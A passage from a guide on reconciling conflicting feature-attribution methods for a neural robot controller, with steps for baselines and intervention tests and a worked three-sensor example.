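4. **Compare before merging.** Calculate the rank correlation and the group shares separately for each joint and each time step. Report how often the methods conflict as well as the average, because a few moments of conflict during a grasp may matter more than hundreds of moments of agreement in mid-air.

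5. **Find the reference level.** Shuffle the weights within each layer to make perhaps 20 random controllers, and give them the sensor readings recorded from the trained one. If two methods correlate at 0.90 on the trained controller and 0.85 on the shuffled ones, training accounts for little of their agreement. A large gap is encouraging but not conclusive, since two filters can also drop the same trained connection.

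6. **Settle the remaining conflicts by changing the input.** Start with the sensors on which the methods differ most. Measure the change in torque first, and then let the robot finish the task, because the closed-loop experiments found that the immediate change in an action is only a rough guide to failure.

The last step needs care because the result of an intervention can depend on how it is done. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested occlusion on a network that finds floods in radar images. Changing only the size and shape of the hidden patches, or the values that replaced them, could produce contradictory heatmaps. An engineer should therefore repeat the test with at least two replacement values. Setting a sensor to zero also can't independently check occlusion with zero, because both are the same calculation.

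In the three-input controller, lowering each reading by 0.1 changes the torque by +0.3 for q, −0.5 for v and −0.1 for p. Setting each reading to zero changes it by +3, −2 and −1. The image feature p has the smallest effect in both tests, so the z+ rule is wrong to rank it first for either purpose. Gradient × input still puts v first and occlusion still puts q first, because each ranking is correct for a different fault. The velocity sensor deserves attention first if the engineer expects the sensors to drift slightly, and the joint encoder does if a sensor might fail and read zero.
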